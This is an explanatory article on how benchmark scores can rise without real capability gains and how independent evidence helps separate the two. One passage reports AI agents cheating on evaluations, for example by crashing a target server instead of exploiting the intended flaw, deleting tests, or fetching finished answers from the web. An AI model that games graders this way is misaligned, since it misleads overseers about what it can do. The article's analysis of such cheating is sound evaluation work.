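# Using corroboration across independent domains to tell genuine AI capability gains from benchmark artifacts

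## Benchmark scores and how they can rise without new capability

Test scores, the most common evidence of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), can rise for reasons that have little to do with what a model can do. Analysts therefore need corroboration to judge whether a model has really improved. When its score on a test jumps, they look for the same improvement in evidence whose errors have different causes, such as unrelated tests, trials on real work, usage and revenue, productivity statistics, and expert judgement. The improvement is probably real if it appears there too, but if only the test score rose, something about the test may explain the jump.

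### What a score measures

A language model is a machine-learning system that writes answers, essays or computer code by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its developer trains it on a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit the text. The developer then trains it further for particular kinds of task, using worked examples or rewards for correct results.

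A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school word problems, and a model's score is the percentage of its final answers that exactly match the answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of benchmarks, separates the task (word problems) and the scoring rule (exact match) from what both are supposed to represent, which for GSM8K is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

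Many newer benchmarks test more than whether a model can give the right answer. To repair a bug in a program, for example, a model has to open files, run commands and read the results, which it does through software called a harness (some researchers say scaffold). The harness contains the model's instructions, the tools it can use, and the rules for trimming the record of its work when that grows too long. Every score on such a benchmark therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

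A benchmark score indicates a capability, much as an exam mark indicates what a student knows. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test result supports claims about what the test is meant to measure.

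A capability gain is an improvement in a model's ability to do a kind of task, including tasks it has not seen before. A benchmark artifact is a rise in score that comes from something specific to the test, its scoring or its reporting rather than from a capability gain. A durable gain is one that lasts on tests written after the model's release and in use outside tests. A single rise in score can easily include some of each.

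### Six ways a score can rise

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include test questions or answers, either exact or rephrased. Suppose someone posts all 200 questions from a chemistry test, with answers, on a student forum. A model trained on data that include the forum scores 85% on the test, while its predecessor scored 60%. On 200 new questions of the same kind, both score 60%.

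*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct check for leaked test questions. The researchers gave four public models a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next test questions in order, with correct answers and, in one case, a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items unaided, but two of the other models lost 1.5 points or less.

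Rephrased copies of test items are harder to find than exact ones. Developers usually scan their training data for passages that match benchmark text, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, acknowledges that this misses anything paraphrased or translated. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) mixed reworded test items into training data at a rate of four in 10,000, their estimate of the natural rate. Accuracy on other, unseen items of the same reasoning benchmark rose by 10 to 11 points. Across their experiments, the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, although the related test used in this case was so hard for one of the models that a real gain might not have shown. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the reworded copies they had found in real training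 data.

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. If the answer key to a 100-question history quiz contains ten errors, a model that has learned the same ten errors from a popular website will beat one that knows the right answers. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that a broken checker had been accepting wrong outputs on one task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. On another task, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. Stanford University (2025) warns that scores from flawed benchmarks can lead developers to put their resources into less capable models.

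A developer can also train towards a test without using any of its questions. For example, a company might write 50,000 practice questions in a law exam's four-option format. Its model could learn to rule out implausible options and finish with a single letter, raising its exam score from 70% to 80% while its answers to clients' open questions stayed the same. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, estimated the size of this effect by giving every model the practice. They compared a mathematics model with several versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. On the published figures, the further-trained versions led by 27 points on average. After every model had the same short training on the benchmark's questions, with a single answer supplied, the lead almost vanished, except for models that had learned from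 a stronger model's worked answers. The practice may also have taught the original model some mathematics, so the comparison is imperfect.

Selective reporting can raise a published score through luck alone. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true score of 70, and the measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the versions vary independently, the best of the 20 will on average score 70 + 1.87 × 2, or nearly 74, and the developer publishes that score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants before launching Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on head-to-head comparisons of models' answers. Real variants tend to miss the same questions, which reduces the inflation. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related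 variants require about the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Outsiders can't see how many variants were tested or how similar they were.

A more favourable harness raises the score without changing the model. For example, a hypothetical model might repair 50 of 100 programs when it has one try at each, and 62 when its harness runs each program and returns the error message. Someone who buys the model with that harness gets a better tool, but the extra 12 points become a benchmark artifact when a comparison credits them to the model.

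Researchers disagree about how much harnesses matter. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that they often matter more than the model, and cite Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of a set of coding tasks under a standard harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark that OpenAI later abandoned as a measure of leading models. But scores also vary between identical runs, and most comparisons run each harness only once. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three widely used harnesses and compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning the same one. On the hardest tasks, changing the harness typically altered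 the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning it. Gaps of 8 to 14 points remained for particular pairings of model and harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also suggests that the harness has a small effect, attributing 0.3% of the variation in which tasks get solved to the harness and 2.7% to the model.

Those two studies mostly concern coding with mature harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) covers other settings and measures how consistently models rank across harnesses, with 1 being perfect consistency. The result ranges from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, with a wide margin of error, to 0.85 on another benchmark. The newer evidence weakens the general claim that harnesses dominate, but the claim may still hold for some kinds of task.

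Finally, scores can rise when a model finds a shortcut that satisfies the grader. A model told to make a failing program pass its tests might delete the tests. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports a search for such cases in old test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In at least 4.8% of the logs from a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, the model succeeded by cheating. It crashed the target server with a flood of requests instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. On two public benchmarks, the rates were 0.3% or lower. *OWE-Bench* (2026) checked all 2,912 trials of its engineering benchmark and found attempts to cheat in 1.3% of them, none of which changed a model's rank.

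These low rates come from tests with some protection against looking up the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models still had web access and fetched the finished repair from a public code site in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

### Level, ranking and rate

People use scores to support claims about the level (how good a model is), the ranking (which model is better) and the rate (how fast models improve). An artifact can undermine one of these claims without affecting the others. The three models below are invented.

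| Model | Released | Original test | New test | Original test after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2024 | 70 | 55 | 84 |
| Birch | 2025 | 80 | 65 | 87 |
| Cedar | 2026 | 90 | 75 | 90 |

Every score drops by 15 points on the new test, so the claim that Cedar solves 90% of such problems was wrong about the level. Cedar still beats Birch, Birch still beats Ash, and the gain is still ten points a year. The last column shows scores on the original test after all three models had practised its format. Cedar still scores 90 and the order is the same, but the rate falls from ten points a year to three, because the older models had been losing marks through lack of practice. A ranking can also fail on its own. Two models that score 90.2 and 89.8 may well swap places on the next test, though 90 remains a fair description of both.

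Model rankings used to be more reliable than the scores themselves. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, looks back at ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that dominated the field in the 2010s. Models ranked in the same order on many other datasets, even one that researchers had built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, but their accuracy changed even between similar datasets. Hardt doesn't expect rankings of language models to be as stable. These models train on vast crawls of the web, outsiders don't know what data each was trained on, and a worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test.

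Recent results are mixed on whether model rankings hold up. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on 89 familiar coding tasks and then on modified versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%, so their order stayed the same, though some of the drop may be because the modified tasks are harder. The ERNIE model, by contrast, fell from first to last. Closely ranked models often have no reliable order to preserve. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard where one model ranked directly above another, and in 391 of them the lead was within the range of chance, even before adjusting for selective reporting.

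There is less evidence about the rate of improvement, which matters most to a forecaster extending a trend line. Wang and Heckel cite earlier experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which equal practice removed apparent gaps between newer and older models, as in the last column of the table. Spiesberger and colleagues hypothesize that as training sets grow, each generation is likely to contain more disguised copies of test items, so part of the measured progress would be contamination. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) also argues that scores improve faster than results in real work, but provides no measurements.

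### How few benchmarks get validated, and how soon they fill up

Benchmark makers could catch many of these problems by testing their own benchmarks. To see how often they do, Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and even a maker's suggestion that the design better captured what users want could count as evidence. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most cases a reader could not tell a small lead from noise. About a third (35.2%) compared the new benchmark with others that measure something similar. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which include several of the field's most watched tests.

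Benchmarks also become saturated, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines as the best models scoring too close together to tell apart and near the highest score anyone has reached. Its index divides the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, then computes exp(−R²), where R is the resulting ratio. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its uncertainty. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above, including 14 at 0.9 or above. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the questions private did not seem to prevent saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

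The count of 29 depends on how the index treats test size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the index uses the square root of the number of questions, so a 400-question test is treated as if it had 20. If the top model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90% on that test, the index is about 0.95. Using all 400 questions gives about 0.38, which is only moderate saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated this check across their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same saturation band.

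Once models score near the maximum on a test, it can no longer measure further improvement, and researchers move to a harder test whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Composite scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one number per model, exist partly to connect scores across such changes. Near-maximum scores may mean that the models have mastered the task, if the benchmark was valid, but models that had learned the answers would score just as high.

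## Why agreement between independent sources is evidence

Other evidence can help show whether a model has mastered a task or only learned the answers, if the two possibilities should produce different results. A model that has mastered bookkeeping should do well on new bookkeeping questions and in a trial at a real firm. There is much less reason to expect that of a model that has memorized an answer key.

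Bayes' rule is the formula for how much such evidence should change the belief that a gain is real. Before the evidence is considered, the prior odds are the probability that the gain is real divided by the probability that it is an artifact. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the gain is real divided by its probability if the gain is an artifact. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. Odds of x to 1 correspond to a probability of x/(x + 1).

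### Four sources, with and without a shared cause

Suppose a model's score jumps on a famous benchmark, and past jumps like it have been real gains as often as artifacts, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. An analyst can then check a private test, a trial on real work, usage figures and expert ratings. Each of these rises with probability 0.8 if the gain is real and 0.4 if it is not, so a rise in any one has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2. A rise from one source alone moves the odds to 2 to 1, which increases the probability that the gain is real from 50% to 67%.

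If the sources are independent, the analyst can multiply their likelihood ratios. When all four rise, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, and confidence reaches 94%. Each source alone is weak evidence because it gives a false alarm in two cases out of five. All four would rise together only 2.6% of the time without a real gain, compared with 41% of the time after one.

Sources are "independent" here if, once we know whether a gain is real, a rise in one doesn't change the chance of a rise in another. Independent sources will still tend to rise together across many models, because real gains lift all of them, but they can't share causes of false rises.

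Now suppose they can. The new model might write in a more polished style that pleases graders, clients, users and experts alike, without being right any more often. When the gain is not real, let this shared cause be present with probability 0.25, and let each source then rise with probability 0.8. Without the shared cause, each rises with probability of about 0.27. Each source's overall rate of false alarms is still 0.4 (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.27), so anyone who checked the sources one at a time would notice no difference. Together, however, they are worth far less:

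| Sources that rose | Likelihood ratio, independent | Confidence | Likelihood ratio, shared cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% | 3.6 | 78% |
| 4 | 16 | 94% | 3.9 | 79% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 4.0 | 80% |

As long as the shared cause remains possible, confidence can never pass 80%, however many sources of this kind agree. After four rises, about 20 of the 21 percentage points of remaining doubt come from the possibility that the shared cause is producing the rises, and a fifth source with the same weakness barely reduces that doubt. A fifth source that polished style can't affect, and that is no more accurate than the others, would raise confidence from 79% to 89%. Ruling out the shared cause altogether would instead raise it to about 99%.

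The result also depends on the analyst's initial confidence. If the analyst had given the gain only a 10% chance of being real, four independent rises would have raised that to 64%, and four rises with the possible shared cause would have raised it to 30%. A source adds no evidence if it is just as likely to rise without a real gain. For example, if usage figures go up after 90% of releases, whether or not the new model is better, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1 and the odds don't change.

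### Counting independent measures

The same problem arises when an analyst averages many benchmarks and hopes that their errors will cancel out. Suppose each score equals the model's true capability plus an error, all the errors have the same variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r. The average of n benchmarks then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m fully independent benchmarks, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent measures:

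m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 benchmarks and r = 0.3, the effective number is 20/6.7, or about 3. Adding 80 more benchmarks of the same kind raises it only to 3.3, because it can never exceed 1/r. Keeping the original 20 benchmarks but cutting r to 0.1 raises it to 6.9. An analyst with money for more testing should therefore usually spend it on a different kind of test.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem for information sources in general in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

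Errors in real collections of benchmarks are less evenly correlated than the formula assumes. For example, ten coding tests that are close copies of one another might have errors correlated at 0.9, while an equally accurate trial in a software firm has errors unrelated to theirs. Together, the ten tests count as 1.1 independent measures, and the trial counts as 1. A plain average of all eleven gives the trial a weight of one-eleventh, when it should be nearly half.

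The correlation between benchmark scores is not a valid estimate of r and can't show by itself how independent the benchmarks are, because scores also correlate when they measure something real. Suppose true differences in capability account for 80% of the variation in each benchmark's scores, and the errors are completely independent. Any two benchmarks will then correlate at 0.8. Putting 0.8 into the formula would count 20 benchmarks as only 1.2 independent measures, when they should count as 20. If the errors instead correlated at 0.3, the scores would correlate at 0.86, which is hard to distinguish from 0.8 in practice.

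### Separating ability from method

Psychologists ran into this difficulty long before AI researchers did. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every test result depends on both the trait the test is meant to measure and the method used to collect and score the answers. They cite a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates' character and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy but at 0.74 with ratings of honesty, mostly because the two sets of ratings shared a method.

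Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure at least two traits by at least two methods each, and to lay out all the correlations in a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. An AI version might measure coding and legal skill, each by multiple-choice questions and by supervised work. In Campbell and Fiske's own made-up example, relabelled for this case, the multiple-choice coding test has these correlations:

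| Compared with | What the two share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, supervised work | Skill | 0.57 |
| Law, multiple choice | Method | 0.51 |
| Law, supervised work | Neither | 0.22 |

The 0.57 is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different measures of the same thing agree. For discriminant validity, which is how well measures of different things can be told apart, the 0.57 should also exceed the 0.22, and ideally the 0.51, and the skills should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them. The gap between 0.51 and 0.22 indicates a method effect, which is agreement that comes from a shared format or scoring method. Without the tests of legal skill, an analyst could not tell how much of the 0.57 to attribute to coding.

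A test can fail by correlating too strongly with tests of other abilities. A well-known test of "social intelligence" had separate parts for memory, comprehension and vocabulary. These parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and each correlated with the matching part of an ordinary mental-ability test at 0.31 to 0.48. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data gave no support for social intelligence as a separate ability.

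One of Campbell and Fiske's examples bears directly on attempts to sum up AI models in a single number. An earlier analysis of tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, in verbal and pictorial form, had attributed 61% of the systematic variation to a general factor, a single dimension underlying all the scores. That factor might be real competence, perhaps from experience in workshops. But all the tests were multiple-choice and used the same kind of answer sheet, so it might instead reflect skill at taking tests. Campbell and Fiske said the factor could not be interpreted until someone added traits and methods that differed more. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of their approach to 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with the same design sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject.

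Campbell and Fiske treated independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between two runs of the same test shows only that the test is reliable. Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence that the test measures what it should, and the evidence gets stronger the more the methods differ. A trial in a software firm is therefore a much more independent check on a multiple-choice coding test than a second multiple-choice coding test, which is only slightly more independent than a rerun of the first.

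### When independence is an illusion

Philosophers of science use the term "robustness analysis" for reaching a result by several independent routes. It includes finding what stays the same across the routes, establishing how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and explaining where it breaks down. The ecologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He was applying the method to mathematical models that he knew to be oversimplified.

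Agreement between sources is good evidence only if their errors are independent, and researchers can be wrong about that for years. In the 1960s and 1970s, many biologists built models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour a trait because groups that have it do better than groups that don't. Almost all the models showed that group selection should rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overpower selection between individuals under a wide range of conditions. In 1978 he reviewed twelve of the models and found that they shared unrealistic assumptions. Each model made at least three of the same five, five models made all five, and every assumption worked against group selection. The models were built by different people, including both sympathizers and sceptics, but that had not made their errors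 independent.

AI evaluations can fail in the same way. Five laboratories might test a model separately but all use the same flawed grading program. Their agreement would protect against a mistake by any one laboratory but not against the flaw in the program.

### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence. *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) presents counterexamples.

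In their model, a hypothesis has a testable consequence, and an instrument reports whether the consequence holds. The instrument either works perfectly or gives positive reports at random. In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. The consequence has a 90% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of working, and a broken one reports positive 20% of the time. Two positive reports from the same instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 80%, while one positive report from each of two independent instruments raises it to only 77%.

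Repetition has the advantage here because it tests the instrument. A broken instrument gives two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time, so a repeated positive raises the probability that the instrument works from 20% to 76%. With two instruments, that probability rises to only 46% for each. For a single consequence, two instruments give stronger evidence than one used twice only if (1 − a)(1 − r) is less than one half, where r is now the chance that an instrument works and a is the chance that a broken one reports positive. In the example the product is 0.64. The advantage of repetition therefore disappears when instruments are already fairly trustworthy, or when broken ones often report positive.

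Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the assumption that a broken instrument gives random reports. If it is instead biased and always gives the same answer, repeating the test doesn't show whether it works. With the numbers above, two positives from one biased instrument leave confidence at 65%, the same as after one, while positives from two independent instruments still raise it to 77%. Claveau's version fits most benchmark artifacts better, because a model that has memorized the answers will score just as well on a rerun. Bovens and Hartmann's version fits a lucky result, which a rerun can expose.

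The thesis still fails in some cases after Claveau's change. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier proved that when instruments are biased, fully independent ones always give stronger support than a single shared one. But testing several consequences of a hypothesis can support it less than testing the same consequence again. In an AI version of one of their examples, an automated grader has a 75% chance of working properly and an 8% chance of passing everything. With a working grader, a model has a 33% chance of passing each of two very hard tests if it has really improved, and a 1% chance if it has not. If a real gain is initially as likely as not, a pass on one test raises its probability to 79%, and a pass on the other test from the same grader lowers it to 67%.

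When the same grader scores both tests, a second pass makes the gain less likely to be real. A model that had really improved would pass both tests only about one time in nine, so a grader that passes everything becomes the better explanation. The probability of such a grader rises from 8% to 39% after the first pass and to 67% after the second. If a separate, equally reliable grader had scored the second test, confidence in the gain would have risen to 93%. Anyone who adds a new subject to a test suite should therefore consider changing the grader too.

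No one knows how often such reversals occur in practice. Claveau and Grenier found that, when the tests share an instrument, a second consequence did worse than a retest in 28% of the combinations of probabilities they examined, but they caution that the combinations are not equally likely in real life. They conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. Some of their other results, on partial independence, depend on a measure that Claveau had introduced. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, found inconsistencies in that measure, which puts those results in doubt but does not affect the grader example. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, conclude more broadly that the value of consistent results depends on how one thinks an unreliable source behaves.

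The philosopher Schupbach considers formal definitions of variety unsatisfactory and proposes an explanatory one, in which a new source adds useful variety if it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, sees limits to this account when the agreeing results come from theoretical models, but the account suits AI evaluation well. If the rival explanation is contamination, questions written after the model's training are useful, but another old public test is not. If the rival explanation is a lenient grader, new questions marked by the same grader won't help.

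### When a source does not move

Often some sources rise and others do not. If a rise would increase confidence that a gain is genuine, the lack of one must reduce it, because confidence beforehand is the average of confidence after each outcome, weighted by probability. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false if taken literally. In the first example, a source has a 0.6 probability of rising, which would raise confidence from 50% to 67%, and a 0.4 probability of not rising, which would lower it to 25%. The weighted average, 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25%, is 50%.

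The size of the reduction depends on how likely the source was to have moved by now. The likelihood ratio for no rise is the probability of no rise if the gain is real, divided by the probability of no rise if it is not. For the sources in the first example, the ratio is 0.2/0.6, or one third. For a slow source, such as national productivity statistics, the ratio can be very close to 1.

Suppose three independent sources have risen, which puts confidence at 89%, and the productivity statistics have not. The probabilities below are invented, but their pattern is typical of a slow source:

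| Time since release | Chance of a rise by then if the gain is real | Chance if it is not | Confidence if there is no rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.10 | 0.05 | 88% |
| 2 years | 0.50 | 0.25 | 84% |
| 5 years | 0.80 | 0.40 | 73% |

Flat statistics lower confidence in the gain by less than one percentage point after six months and by 16 points after five years. A rise at any of these times would have doubled the odds and taken confidence to 94%. So early on, a slow source can support a gain but can't do much to refute it. Anyone who cites flat statistics as evidence against a gain should say when the statistics ought to have moved, preferably before looking at them.

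Finding no rise is also different from not measuring. If nobody has run a trial on real work, there is no evidence from one for or against the gain. If someone has run one and kept the result private, the missing result may matter a great deal. Suppose a developer announces that its new model improved on four independent tests, each with the probabilities from the first example. If the developer ran only those four, confidence is 94%. If it ran ten and the other six showed no improvement, the likelihood ratio is 16 × (1/3)⁶, or about 0.02, and confidence is 2%. For a reader who knows only that the developer ran ten tests and would have announced four improvements whenever it had at least four, confidence is 62%.

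A capability gain may be real even if a source that should reflect it shows no change. Campbell and Fiske listed three possibilities when two measures fail to agree: neither is adequate, one of them measures something else, or the supposed trait is not a single thing. For example, a model might improve sharply on coding tests but have no measured effect in software firms. The tests may be contaminated, or the firms may have measured the effect badly. Or "coding ability" may cover several skills, and the model may have improved at short, self-contained problems but not at changing a large program that other people wrote.

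## How benchmark scores are combined into one capability measure

A model's rank on a coding test is a good guide to its rank on a mathematics test, which would not be true if its abilities were a collection of separate skills. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, −1 when they put them in opposite orders, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median for a pair of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only modestly lower, at 0.68, for pairs in different categories.

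Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose two tests each rank nine models, three from each of three years. The tests rank the models within each year in opposite orders, but both place every newer model above every older one. The rank correlation is still 0.8. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. An analyst who wants to know whether this month's model is more capable than last month's needs the correlation among models of similar age, which is probably lower than the published medians.

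People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found the same pattern among 591 language models on 12 tests, and a general factor fitted their data well. Researchers still dispute what that factor is.

### The dimension that most scores share

Principal component analysis reduces a large table of scores to a few summary numbers. It first finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. The more closely scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, the more of the table's variation this sum accounts for, up to nearly all of it. The method then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

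Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The largest component accounts for about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even: 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (mathematics problems). A model therefore scores high on this component by doing well across the benchmarks.

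Only one other component exceeded what random data would produce, and only slightly. It has positive weights on tests where a model operates a computer or does simulated office work, and negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Checking a gain against unrelated tests may therefore miss a real improvement, since a developer that concentrates on office work may improve there without improving in advanced mathematics.

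Many models had no scores on many of the tests, so Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar cases. This is a weakness in the analysis, because the method can itself make scores look more alike than they are.

### From scattered scores to one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmark scores without filling in missing ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Its dataset had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. Averaging each model's available scores would have been misleading, because a strong model tested only on hard benchmarks would have looked weak.

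Their solution was to estimate the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0% and 100%, so models get nearly the same score on a benchmark that is far too easy or far too hard for them. When the slope is steep, a small difference in capability produces a large difference in score.

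Ho and colleagues estimated the capability of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.60. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, at 0 and its slope at 1. GPT-4's predicted score on WinoGrande is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83%. The table repeats the calculation for three stronger models and adds an invented harder test with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 3.

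| Model | Estimated capability | Predicted on WinoGrande | Predicted on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 88% | 40% |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 91% | 63% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93% | 84% |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the predicted score rises by 10 points on WinoGrande and by 66 on the harder test, though the difference in capability is the same. The simple formula ignores guessing, which scores about 50% on a test with two options per question, but Epoch AI's index allows for it. Real scores for a single model can be just as far apart, as with GPT-5 mini, which Epoch AI lists at 78% on a mock mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath.

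The formula can compare two benchmarks even if no model has taken both, provided that models with some tests in common link them. Suppose three tests, Easy, Middle and Hard, all have a slope of 1. An older model scores 73% on Easy and 27% on Middle. On the logistic curve, 73% means the model's capability is one unit above the test's difficulty, and 27% means it is one unit below, so Middle is two units harder than Easy. A newer model scores 73% on Middle and 50% on Hard, so Hard is one unit harder than Middle. The newer model is therefore two units more capable than the older one, and the formula predicts that it would score 95% on Easy, which it has not taken.

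The links conflict in real data, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A mild penalty discourages extreme values. Ho and colleagues left out any model with fewer than four scores because it would have had too few links to the rest.

The scores determine only relative positions. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving every slope. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for Celsius. Epoch AI fixed both for the public index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% better than a model at 130. The scale has no maximum.

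### Why each value needs a date

Epoch AI fits all its data at once, so a new benchmark can change the value of a model that nobody has retested. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. *The Epoch Brief* listed Fable 5.1 at 166 on 23 October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and had Astra at 169 by 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Anyone who compared a September value with a November one could mistake a revision for progress.

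The November edition also reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists both at the top of the index.

Epoch AI also switched that month to a Bayesian version of its statistical model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best fit. The switch moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. It also makes it possible to estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

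A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so an analyst may have to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one, and the choice of replacement can affect the result. With a slope of 1, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that this choice affects the new version of the ECI.

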